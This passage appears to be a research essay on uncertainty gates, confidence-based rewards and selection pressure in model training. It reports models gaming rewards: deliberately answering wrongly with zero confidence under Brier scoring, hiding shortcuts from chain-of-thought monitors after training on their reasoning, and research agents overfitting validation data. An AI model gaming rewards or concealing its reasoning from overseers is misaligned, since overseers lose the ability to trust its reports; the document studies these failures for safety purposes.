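The theorem doesn't explain the fall nearly as well. If majority answers never changed, accuracy in this example would reach 50% and stay there. He and colleagues define collapse as the point where the reward agrees with the truth less than 1% of the time. A model can get there only if its original majority answers were nearly all wrong, or if training changed them, contrary to the theorem's first assumption. It seems much more likely that training changed them, since the model had been doing well earlier in the run. All the problems share one set of weights, so an update that sharpens the answer to one problem can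 change the answers to others.

Experiments on single problems support this reading. He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, with the trajectory-level reward. In 22 cases the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The answer changed in the other three, twice for the better. But when the researchers trained on six problems whose highest-rewarded answers were mostly wrong, the model learned to solve two unrelated problems outside the training set it had previously got wrong.

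### Small datasets

Training on few enough problems avoids the collapse. He et al. trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps with the majority-vote reward. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

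They then picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps every majority answer in training was wrong, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved. They argue that a small dataset changes the model only locally, so the model memorises a few answers, right or wrong, and otherwise behaves much as before. In line with this, the policy trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from the starting model in KL divergence as the one trained on 32.

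This probably explains much of RENT's success, since its AIME and AMC sets held 30 and 83 problems. Confidence rewards can help adapt a model to a small set of questions, but they are not a useful substitute for correct answers in large-scale training.

The larger runs use no information from outside the model's own probabilities. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such methods, that training signals become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence. He and colleagues tried a partial remedy on a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model checked whether its own expression hit the target, which is far easier than finding an expression that does. Around step 200, these checks became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered,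 and the model's actual success rate kept rising. With the smallest base model, this worked for only one of two wordings of the checking instruction.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers who know the correct answers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately instead of for being confident.

Suppose the model gives an answer along with a stated confidence c between 0 and 1, and that its real chance of being right is p. A scoring rule sets one reward for a right answer and another for a wrong one, both depending on c. The rule is proper if the model gets the highest expected reward by stating c = p. The best-known example is the Brier score:

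reward = −(1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong

Take a question that the model answers correctly 70% of the time. If it states a confidence of 0.9, its expected reward is −(0.7 × 0.01) − (0.3 × 0.81) = −0.25. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier reward | Reward equal to the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.7 |
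| 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | 1.0 |

The Brier reward is highest on average when the stated confidence is 0.7, the true probability that the answer is right, whereas a reward for confidence alone is always highest at 1. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives a reward of ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1.

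### Answering wrongly on purpose

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets the best expected score for a given answer by stating its true confidence, but the model also chooses the answer. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence gets an average Brier score of −0.21. A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 gets a score of 0, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence reflects that.

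Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, published in July, call this confidence reward hacking. The obvious remedy is to add a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Whether this works depends on how much weight the Brier score has. If that weight is k, an honest model's expected reward is

p − k·p(1 − p)

With k = 1 this equals p², so a better chance of being right always raises the reward. (Tan and colleagues credit this version to earlier work by Damani and colleagues.) With k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a question the model would get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt is worth −0.12, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberate mistake.

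Tan and colleagues derive a general test of whether a model can lose reward by becoming more likely to be right. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Under a proper rule, an honest model's expected reward changes with its probability p of being right at the rate f(p) − g(p). Raising p therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as f(c) is at least g(c) at every confidence level. In a sensible scheme, f rises with confidence and g falls, so the gap is smallest at the lowest confidence and only needs to be checked there. The Brier score alone fails the test because, at confidence 0, a right answer receives −1 and a wrong one receives 0. With the bonus for correctness, these rewards become 1 − k and 0, so the scheme passes only if k is at most 1.

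They also show that every scheme that passes is a weighted combination of simple quizzes, plus fixed rewards that do not favour wrong answers. Each quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. When t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Because the combination can include quizzes with different values of t, training on it is like preparing the model for many possible handoff thresholds at once.

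To see whether models respond to these incentives, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several datasets. In one, the model answers questions about supplied texts, but the researchers had removed two texts at random, so some questions were much harder than others. Accuracy on that dataset was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
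| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the calculation predicts. By the end of training it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The incentive didn't always have this effect. Setting k = 2 barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, but reduced it to almost zero on a harder set. Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent every loss of accuracy. One scheme that passes the test, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, reduced accuracy on the easier problems in the harder set from 53% to 33%. With k = 1, accuracy on those problems fell by only two points.

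For a gate, this failure is milder than the collapse that follows from rewarding high confidence. A confidence of 0 is accurate when the answer is wrong, and a gate that used it would call the mentor, though the mentor would then have to handle questions that the model could often have answered. After collapse, the model gives wrong answers with high confidence, so the gate doesn't call the mentor.

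Proper scoring requires training questions with correct answers, whereas the confidence rewards of 2025 were meant to work without such answers. Even a model that learns accurate confidence on those questions may still be confidently wrong on unfamiliar ones, where a gate matters most.

### Training on written reasoning

A training run at Google shows a similar effect when the signal is the model's written reasoning rather than an uncertainty score. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. To estimate what happens when training acts on this reasoning directly, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng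 (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Over the run, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less in its reasoning, measured by how often it used terms related to hacking. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

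Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning led the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, rather than training in general.

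## How much selection pressure does a deployment-only gate face?

A deployment-only gate puts no selection pressure on the policy during training, but some pressure can arise afterwards. An agent that retries whenever the gate fires favours actions with a low uncertainty score, and so does a company that ships whichever model triggers the fewest handoffs. The size of the effect depends mostly on how many alternatives there are, and we can calculate it in simple cases.

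### A thousand behaviours

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 behaviours. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Kind | Number | Estimated value | True value | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Novel and flagged | 98 | 3 | −5 | 2 |
| Blind spot | 2 | 3 | −5 | 0.1 |

Training uses only the estimated values, so it overrates 100 of the behaviours. Let λ = 2 and τ = 1, and let a handoff be worth 0.5, because the mentor completes the task but takes longer.

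Under the penalty, a familiar behaviour scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a flagged one scores 3 − 4 = −1, and a blind spot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. The trained policy therefore always picks a blind spot, and its true return is −5. As with the waxed corridor, no value of λ fixes this, and any value above zero makes blind spots score higher than flagged behaviours.

Without the penalty, all 100 overrated behaviours look equally good. If the policy picks evenly among them, the gate hands over 98% of the time and the agent fails the other 2%, for an average of 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.39. If training instead settles on a single behaviour, the average over many training runs would still be 0.39, but 98% of runs would produce a policy that always hands over and 2% would produce one that always fails.

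If the gate is active during training, a flagged behaviour earns the mentor's reward of 0.5 in practice runs, while familiar behaviours earn 1 and blind spots appear to earn 3. A learning algorithm that takes overrides into account therefore again learns to choose the blind spots, even though the reward formula contains no uncertainty term.

Small changes to the example can reverse the result. If the estimator flagged both blind spots, the penalised policy would choose a familiar behaviour and earn 1, while the gated policy would keep proposing overrated behaviours and handing over every time, for 0.5. If the blind spots had an estimated value of 3.1 instead of 3, plain training would choose them every time and the gate would never fire. A deployment-only gate therefore depends on the absence of a strong link between what the model overrates and what the estimator misses. Such a link is quite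 possible when one ensemble supplies both the predicted reward and the uncertainty estimate, since an error that all its members share can raise the predicted reward and keep disagreement low.

If each of the 100 overrated behaviours independently has a 2% chance of being a blind spot for the estimator, there is an 87% chance of at least one blind spot, which is enough to ruin the penalised policy. That policy's average return is −4.2, against 0.39 for the gate. The penalty does better only if the chance of a miss is below about 1 in 1,100 for each behaviour. With 10,000 overrated behaviours within reach, it would have to be below about 1 in 115,000. The gate's average return would not change with the number of behaviours, because it depends only on the share of misses.

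### Handing over or trying again

These figures assume that the mentor takes over when the gate fires. The agent could instead propose another action and submit that to the gate. This is an attractive option with a language model, because drawing another sample takes little compute and a mentor's time is expensive.

A missed failure is an action that passes the gate and then goes wrong. Let p be the share of the policy's proposals that pass the gate, and q the share that would be missed failures. A handoff replaces only the flagged proposals, so missed failures occur at rate q. If the agent instead retries until a proposal passes, every executed action comes from the passing share, and missed failures make up q/p of executed actions. In the example, q and p are both 0.02, because the only overrated behaviours that pass are the blind spots. Retrying therefore takes 50 attempts on average,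 and the action that finally passes always fails.

Mixed rules fall in between. If the agent makes at most k proposals before handing over, the rate is (q/p)(1 − (1 − p)^k). For the same policy and the same gate, this gives:

| What the agent does | Missed failures |
|---|---|
| Hands over as soon as the gate fires | 2% |
| Makes up to 5 proposals, then hands over | 9.6% |
| Draws 16 proposals, takes the one with the lowest score and hands over if even that is flagged | 28% |
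| Retries until a proposal passes | 100% |

Retrying is almost harmless when the gate seldom fires. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.02, it raises the rate of missed failures from 2% to 2.1%. But the relevant pass rate is the one in the agent's current situation. A gate that passes 95% of proposals over a year may pass very few on the agent's first day in a new building, which is when retrying is most dangerous.

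The guarantee for handoffs applies to each decision separately. The mentor may take the agent somewhere it would not have reached alone, such as the far side of the new corridor, where the policy may have a higher q. The mentor can also make mistakes, which q doesn't include.

### Measuring the pressure in nats

KL divergence measures these kinds of selection on a common scale. If selection changes the probability of each behaviour b from P(b) to P′(b), the divergence in nats is the sum of P′(b) ln(P′(b)/P(b)) over all behaviours. If an attempt passes the gate with probability p, retrying until one passes multiplies the probability of every passing behaviour by 1/p, so the divergence is exactly −ln p nats.

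The usual comparison is best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the system's original distribution is about ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

| Selection | Nats |
|---|---|
| Retrying, 95% of proposals pass | 0.05 |
| Retrying, half pass | 0.69 |
| Best of 16 | 1.8 |
| Retrying, 2% pass | 3.9 |
| Best of 60,000 | 10 |

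So a gate that rarely fires exerts very little pressure even with retries, and one that nearly always fires exerts more than best-of-16 sampling.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely contain a repeat. This is usually true of long texts but often false for a robot with a dozen possible moves.

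Training typically moves a policy much further. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised language models against a learned reward using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The KL divergence from the initial policy grew with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling, and roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. But they warn against using KL to compare different methods, because a policy can change a great deal in ways unrelated to the reward, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. When they plotted true quality against the learned reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The comparison between retrying and best-of-16 is more reliable, since both only resample from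 one fixed policy.

The number of nats a policy moves from its starting point also limits how much error selection can pick up, if the errors are normally distributed. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove that when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves K nats can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). The same argument works for any normally distributed quantity, including the amount by which an uncertainty score understates the model's error. If σ is the standard deviation of that understatement, selection can raise its average by at most 0.32σ at 0.05 nats and 1.9σ at 1.8 nats.

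More data adds little room for stronger optimisation. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain stops growing once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant human comparisons behind the learned reward. Developers would have to square that number to double the useful number of nats. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a large reward model standing in for human judges and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. These numbers may not apply to an uncertainty estimator, which isn't a reward model, but pressure of 0.05 nats is tiny by this standard.

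The σ√(2K) limit fails when extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses a proxy reward equal to the true value plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed in this sense, some policies do arbitrarily well on the proxy even after a KL penalty, while their true value stays about where it started. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimizing with the same penalty increases the true value.

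Another weakness of KL divergence is that it can stay small when a rare disaster becomes much more likely. Suppose a policy enters a particular blind spot once in a million decisions, and some change raises that to once in a thousand. The KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, because it averages over everything the policy does and the policy still behaves as before 99.9% of the time. Retrying with a 95% pass rate produces a KL divergence about nine times as large but can't make any behaviour more than 5.3% more likely.

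For severe failures, the better measure is therefore the largest factor by which selection can multiply the probability of any one behaviour. That factor is at most 1/p for retrying and n for best-of-n, while training has no such limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that runs from KL towards this worst case. In the worst case, the bound for best-of-n becomes ln n. A plain handoff doesn't raise the probability of any of the policy's own actions in the current decision.

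### One policy or every policy

A training penalty needs an uncertainty score that is right for every policy within reach, because training can favor any policy whose score is too low. MOPO's assumption that u is never smaller than the model's error is a requirement of this kind. A deployment-only gate needs a score that is right only for the policy that training produced, in the situations that policy actually meets.

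Designers can test the second requirement directly. They freeze the policy, run it on n independent cases and label each one according to whether the action passed the gate and then failed. The share of such cases estimates q. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of this estimate being off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the designers want the estimate to hold for N policies at once, the chances of error add up to at most 2Ne^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ, the acceptable risk of being wrong, gives

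ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 labelled cases and 95% confidence, the uncertainty ε is 0.043 for one policy and 0.094 for a million. It only roughly doubles because it depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, N.

But a neural network has far more than a million alternatives. One with a million weights of 16 bits each can take 2^16,000,000 forms, and the formula gives an error of about 74 for a rate that can't exceed 1. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 2.2 billion labelled cases. Trained networks often generalise much better than this count suggests, so a penalty could still work, but a simple test of this kind gives no guarantee for every policy that training could reach.

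An error of 0.043 is still large when failures are rare. If 20 of the 1,000 cases were missed failures, the true rate could be anything from zero to 6.3%. If none were, an exact calculation puts the rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That limit would rise to 1.7% if the designers had searched through a million policies for one with no missed failures.

The test's usefulness depends on the cases it includes. If the cleaners start waxing the floor a week after the test, the result no longer applies. The designers must also repeat the test whenever they retrain the policy.

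### Choosing among finished models

Designers might train several policies and use a test to choose one. MacDermott's post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this differs in kind from training on the test. In the post's example, one training idea in ten yields a good model, and the test is right 90% of the time. If the designers save the test for the end, 50% of the models that pass are good, compared with only about 10% if they train on it.

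The 50% follows from Bayes' theorem. The 10% is a judgement about how training would go, and MacDermott says nobody can be sure of it. The post illustrates the reasoning with an analogy. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence into French and gives a prize to the first who can. The winner probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize before people reach him, so the first passer-by looks up the translation.

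MacDermott gives several caveats. Instead of searching at random, real developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next, which moves them some way towards training on the test. The result also depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of models are good, and good models are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, discarding failures raises the share of good models to only about 2%. However, several independent tests filter better than one. In the original example, adding a second independent test that is also right 90% of the time would raise the share from 50% to 90%.

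A commenter objected that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently. If alignment is easy, many of them will work, and if it is hard, perhaps none will. MacDermott agreed that the method matters only when some ideas work and others don't. Suppose it is equally likely that a fifth of the ideas work or that none do, so that the average is still 10%. Developers who retry until a model passes will always end up with a passing model, even if every idea is bad, so the chance that this model is good falls from 50% to 35%. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is only 19%, because ten failures are evidence that none of the ideas work.

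A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, makes a more general objection. After the test,

odds of good to bad = odds before the test × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

Training on the test usually pushes the last factor towards 1, but it may also raise the first. In MacDermott's example, training on the test would be the better choice if it produced good models more than half the time, even if the test then became worthless. According to the reply, this could happen when a test steers a model early, before the model is capable enough to fake the result. MOPO offers some support for this, since its uncertainty penalty turned a failing policy into a good one on the half-cheetah's jumping task.

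Cost also matters because, at these pass rates, developers need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one model that passes. According to the reply, developers who can afford only one run should care most about what improves its chance of passing.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for using some measures of good behaviour in training, perhaps many, and reserving others for evaluation. Any such measure is much more useful for evaluation if developers keep it out of training.

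A company using an uncertainty gate can easily choose the wrong test. In the example of 1,000 behaviours, suppose each training run settles on one overrated behaviour at random. A company that trains ten policies and ships the one with the fewest handoffs has an 18% chance of shipping one with a blind spot, compared with 2% if it ships the first policy it trains. With a hundred policies, the chance is 87%. Among these policies, a lack of handoffs is a sign that the gate is failing. MacDermott's argument assumes a test that good models are more likely to pass, so the company would have to count real failures in its trial instead of handoffs.

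### Reusing a held-out test

Even a test that counts real failures can become less reliable if designers use it repeatedly. The labelled cases are a sample, and some policies will do better on that sample than in general. If designers keep the policies that score well, they gradually select ones that happen to suit the sample. This problem is different from blind spots in the uncertainty score, because labels based on actual outcomes are correct even where the score is wrong.

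Much of the theory comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). The formula for N policies assumes that the designers list all the policies before they see any results. If each result influences the next policy, they can't know in advance which policies they will test. Dwork and colleagues observe that the number of possible final policies is still finite if the feedback is short, because k bits of feedback can lead to at most 2^k of them. Ten yes-or-no answers about 1,000 labelled cases therefore allow at most 1,024 final policies, which raises ε from 0.043 to 0.073. Twenty answers allow about a million, which gives the 0.094 above.

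They also designed a procedure called Thresholdout that limits the feedback. If the analyst's result on the training data agrees with the held-out data, the procedure only confirms it. It returns a number, with noise added, only when the two disagree. The held-out data can then support a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, provided the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

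Exact scores without such protection can be much riskier. An attacker can submit random guesses, note which ones score above average, and combine those by majority vote into a predictor that does well only on that test. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reports that k adaptive questions about n cases can inflate the score on a yes-or-no task by an amount on the order of √(k/n). For 100 questions and 1,000 cases, that is about 0.3, up to a constant factor. If the designers had fixed the same 100 policies in advance, the error would be at most 0.064.

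In ordinary use, developers fall far short of this worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants saw their scores on one part of the test data throughout, while a second part stayed hidden until the end. In most competitions the two scores matched closely, and even among the best entries any overfitting was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Several of the exceptions had very small test sets, and in others the organisers had not divided the data at random, so the two parts differed in kind. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such differences may be a more pressing problem than reusing test data. The differences are also the greater concern for a gate used on a newly waxed floor.

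More recent experiments gave similar results. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each kind of model, they drew 30 random training settings and compared the one that did best on the test data with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, usually less than the variation between repeated runs. When they tuned every model on the test data, the best model on each task stayed the same. Picking the best of 30 random settings applies at most 2.4 nats of selection pressure, and Fregonara and colleagues note that methods which learn from earlier results could overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which reanalyses a large number of tuning runs, found no harm from overfitting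 to the validation data in about 60% of them.

AI systems now do some of this searching themselves. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes Claude-based research agents that worked to improve models on eight tasks, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents could request validation scores but couldn't read the validation examples, and their results on hidden data improved along with those scores. When the score was replaced with a single bit showing only whether the latest model was the best so far, the agents did as well or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, validation and hidden-data scores differed by at most 1.9 percentage points.

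The results were different when the researchers gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to training on a penalty, where the policy receives a score for every step. But the researchers changed the instructions and the access together, and on several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from access alone.

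Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting. They summarised each agent's method in at most 128 tokens and asked a fresh agent, without the validation data, to reproduce the result. The fresh agent fell short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64. A similar check might work for a policy that designers chose for its few handoffs, if they retrained it from the same recipe with a new random seed and saw whether handoffs stayed rare. In the example of 1,000 behaviours, if the original policy had landed on a blind spot by luck, the retrained one would do so only 2% of the time.

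More detailed feedback can also reveal more about the test data. In a competition with a single ranking, an entry reveals something new only when it beats the current best, but with several criteria, many more entries are the best under some weighting, and each of them reveals something. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that for a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of entries, k. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the test set has to grow with √k.

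Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the average score, the attacker's entry ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in about half of the trials. When it revealed the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier one had dominated, this happened in 95% of trials. On one benchmark the rate rose from under 1% to 99%. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, a team that tests many gated policies on one set of cases would be safer if it learned only whether each policy beats the last, and not its missed failures, handoffs and rewards for every type of situation.

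## Do the failures of a gate kept out of training do less harm?

A gate kept out of training still misses some failures. If people expect these misses to be more benign than a penalised policy's failures, they could mean that the misses are rarer, not aimed at errors with a high predicted reward, or easier to notice. A gate could have any one of these advantages without the others.

All three claims start from the premise that training did not teach the policy to prefer low scores. They also need some premises that keeping the score out of training does not guarantee:

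- The policy's errors are not concentrated where the estimator errs.
- The mentor can still rescue the situation when the gate fires.
- The mentor is available and competent.

A simple formula shows how much depends on them. Let f be the share of the policy's proposed actions that would do harm if nobody intervened, m the share of those harmful actions that the gate misses, and s the share of the flagged harmful actions that the mentor manages to prevent. Then

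harm rate = f × (1 − (1 − m) × s)

With a perfect mentor, s is 1 and the harm rate is f × m. A penalised policy without a gate has a harm rate of f, but its f is much smaller if the penalty works. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of a plainly trained policy's proposed actions are harmful, compared with 5% of a penalised policy's, and that a gate on the plainly trained policy misses 2% of its harmful actions. With a perfect mentor, the gated policy does harm 1.8% of the time, which is better than the penalised policy's 5%. If the mentor prevents only 90% of the flagged harm, the gated policy's rate rises to 10.6%, which is worse than the penalised policy's.

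### What plain training aims at

Keeping the uncertainty score out of training removes the policy's incentive to seek low scores, but not its incentive to choose actions whose rewards are overestimated. On the half-cheetah jumping task, for example, training with MOPO's penalty succeeded, while training without a penalty failed. A policy trained without the penalty can therefore propose bad actions far more often than a penalised one, and it proposes them because their predicted reward is high.

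Unlike an uncertainty penalty, plain training doesn't select for errors that the estimator misses. If the policy and the estimator err independently, the errors the estimator misses are typical of the policy's errors overall.

Each miss does just as much damage when the gate is kept out of training. In the example of 1,000 behaviours, the loss from a blind spot is 5 points whether a penalty led the policy to it or the gate failed to fire. Where keeping the gate out of training reduces harm, it does so by making misses less frequent.

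### HULA

The cleanest test of a gate kept out of training is HULA, by Singi and colleagues. The uncertainty score is the variance of the return, meaning how widely the agent's results would vary if it carried on alone from its current situation. During training the agent keeps two running estimates for each situation and action. Q(s,a) is the expected return, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and M(s,a) is the expected square of the return. The variance follows from these:

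Var(R) = M(s,a) − Q(s,a)²

The agent can learn M from its own experience, one step at a time. The return R is the next reward r plus γ times the return R′ from the following situation, so R² = r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′². After each step, the agent moves its estimate of M towards

r² + 2γr·Q(s′,a′) + γ²·M(s′,a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. (Singi and colleagues print the middle term without the factor r, which is probably a misprint.) At deployment, the gate calls an expert whenever the variance reaches a threshold. Designers can change the number of calls by moving the threshold, without retraining.

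The test used three small grid worlds. Two have slippery ground, where the agent moves as it intends with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. One of these, the "trap world", has traps that end the attempt, and the other has a risky shortcut. In the third world the agent sees only the 5 × 5 patch of cells around it, and some places look identical.

Singi and colleagues compared HULA with an agent that could also call the expert during training, as one of its actions, with a fixed penalty deducted from its reward for each call. They trained versions of this agent with different penalties and applied no penalty at deployment. In the slippery worlds, training each version took about 70,000 expert calls, while training HULA took none.

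For the same number of calls at deployment, HULA earned about as much in the trap world as the agent that had trained with the expert. In the third world it earned more with a budget of three to eight calls and about the same with a larger one. In the shortcut world it earned less. HULA had learned to go around, while the other agent headed for the shortcut and called for help there. But the other agent did not learn to finish the shortcut world with only two calls under any penalty for calling that Singi and colleagues tried, whereas HULA adapted easily to a budget of that size.

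These results show that a gate can work without a mentor in training, but the conditions were favourable. The agents were trained and deployed on the same maps, so they never met an unfamiliar place. The expert always chose the best action, and in the slippery worlds its moves never slipped.

The variance of returns also isn't purely epistemic, since no amount of data would make the slippery ground less random. More seriously, the variance can be low when the agent most needs help. If a situation leads to a return of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, then Q is 5, M is 50 and the variance is 25. If it leads to 0 every time, the variance is zero and the gate doesn't fire. Singi and colleagues reason that help is less useful when the outcome is certain, but this holds only when the agent is certain to succeed.

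HULA also does not show whether an uncertainty score works better as a gate or as a penalty, because the other agent was penalised for calls, not for uncertainty. To find out, researchers would have to train one policy with the score as a penalty, train another on the plain reward, gate the second with the same score, and count the failures of both. None of the studies discussed here did this. The claim that a gate's misses are rarer than a penalised policy's failures therefore rests on theory, invented examples and indirect evidence about each premise.

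### When the policy and the estimator miss the same thing

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training but not afterwards. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a gate helps with this problem in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. At deployment it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and keep going right. A second agent, which had trained with the coin in random places, served as the mentor.

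Trinh and colleagues first tried five scores based on the policy's action probabilities, such as their entropy. The agent always did better with help than without it. But it made most of its calls for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely called when it met the coin in the middle of the level. An anomaly detector that flagged unusual observations did better, especially when it used the policy's internal features instead of the raw image.

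Trinh and colleagues then tried calling the mentor at random, with the same probability at every step. This clearly beat all five scores based on action probabilities and did about as well as the anomaly detector. They suspect random calls worked because many came early, before the agent had made its mistake.

To find out what the scores lacked, Trinh and colleagues trained two call rules directly on the deployment levels, which real designers usually can't do. The rule that used the screen image called on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The rule that used only the policy's internal features called less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), because it had learned to call near ledges, where the coin often lay. They conclude that the policy's features probably don't represent the coin at all. The policy earned its reward by running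 right, so it didn't need the coin's position.

This is strong evidence against the premise that the policy's errors are ones the estimator can detect. The gate was not used in training, yet several of its scores failed to flag the policy's errors because they depended on the same incomplete features. Suppose that f is 10%, the mentor is perfect, and an estimator misses 20% of errors in general. The formula then gives a harm rate of 2%. If shared features raise the estimator's miss rate to 80% for this policy, the harm rate rises to 8%.

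Another problem is that ordinary training can lower uncertainty scores based on action probabilities, even when the reward formula contains no uncertainty term. Training makes rewarded actions more probable, so the policy grows more confident in whatever earned it reward, including running past the place where a coin might be.

An estimator with its own features avoids some of this overlap, but independence alone isn't enough. In CoinRun, the anomaly detector that used the raw image was only slightly better than the scores based on action probabilities, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

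The difficulty extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 19 environments, including grid navigation, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent never works with the mentor during training, and it faces changed tasks at deployment. A rule decides at every step which of them acts, so the agent can also take control back. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for finding such rules and evaluated more than 2,600 of the resulting rules. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of the best possible rule. The researchers attribute this gap more to the simple form of the rules than to how they chose among them.

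Their method for choosing a rule is useful in its own right because it takes none of the mentor's time. They train a weaker copy of the agent on a few tasks, use the finished agent as its mentor, and select the rule that works best for this pair. Designers need only a rough idea of how well the agent will do on the new tasks to decide how weak to make the copy.

### Missed failures and false alarms on robots

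Studies of robot arms give a better idea of how many failures a gate misses. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successes, for policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations. Its best-performing score uses a network that turns familiar observations into random noise with a known distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre of that distribution, and the score is its squared distance from the centre. Xu and colleagues use successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the course of a task, so that at most 5% of further successful runs should cause a false alarm.

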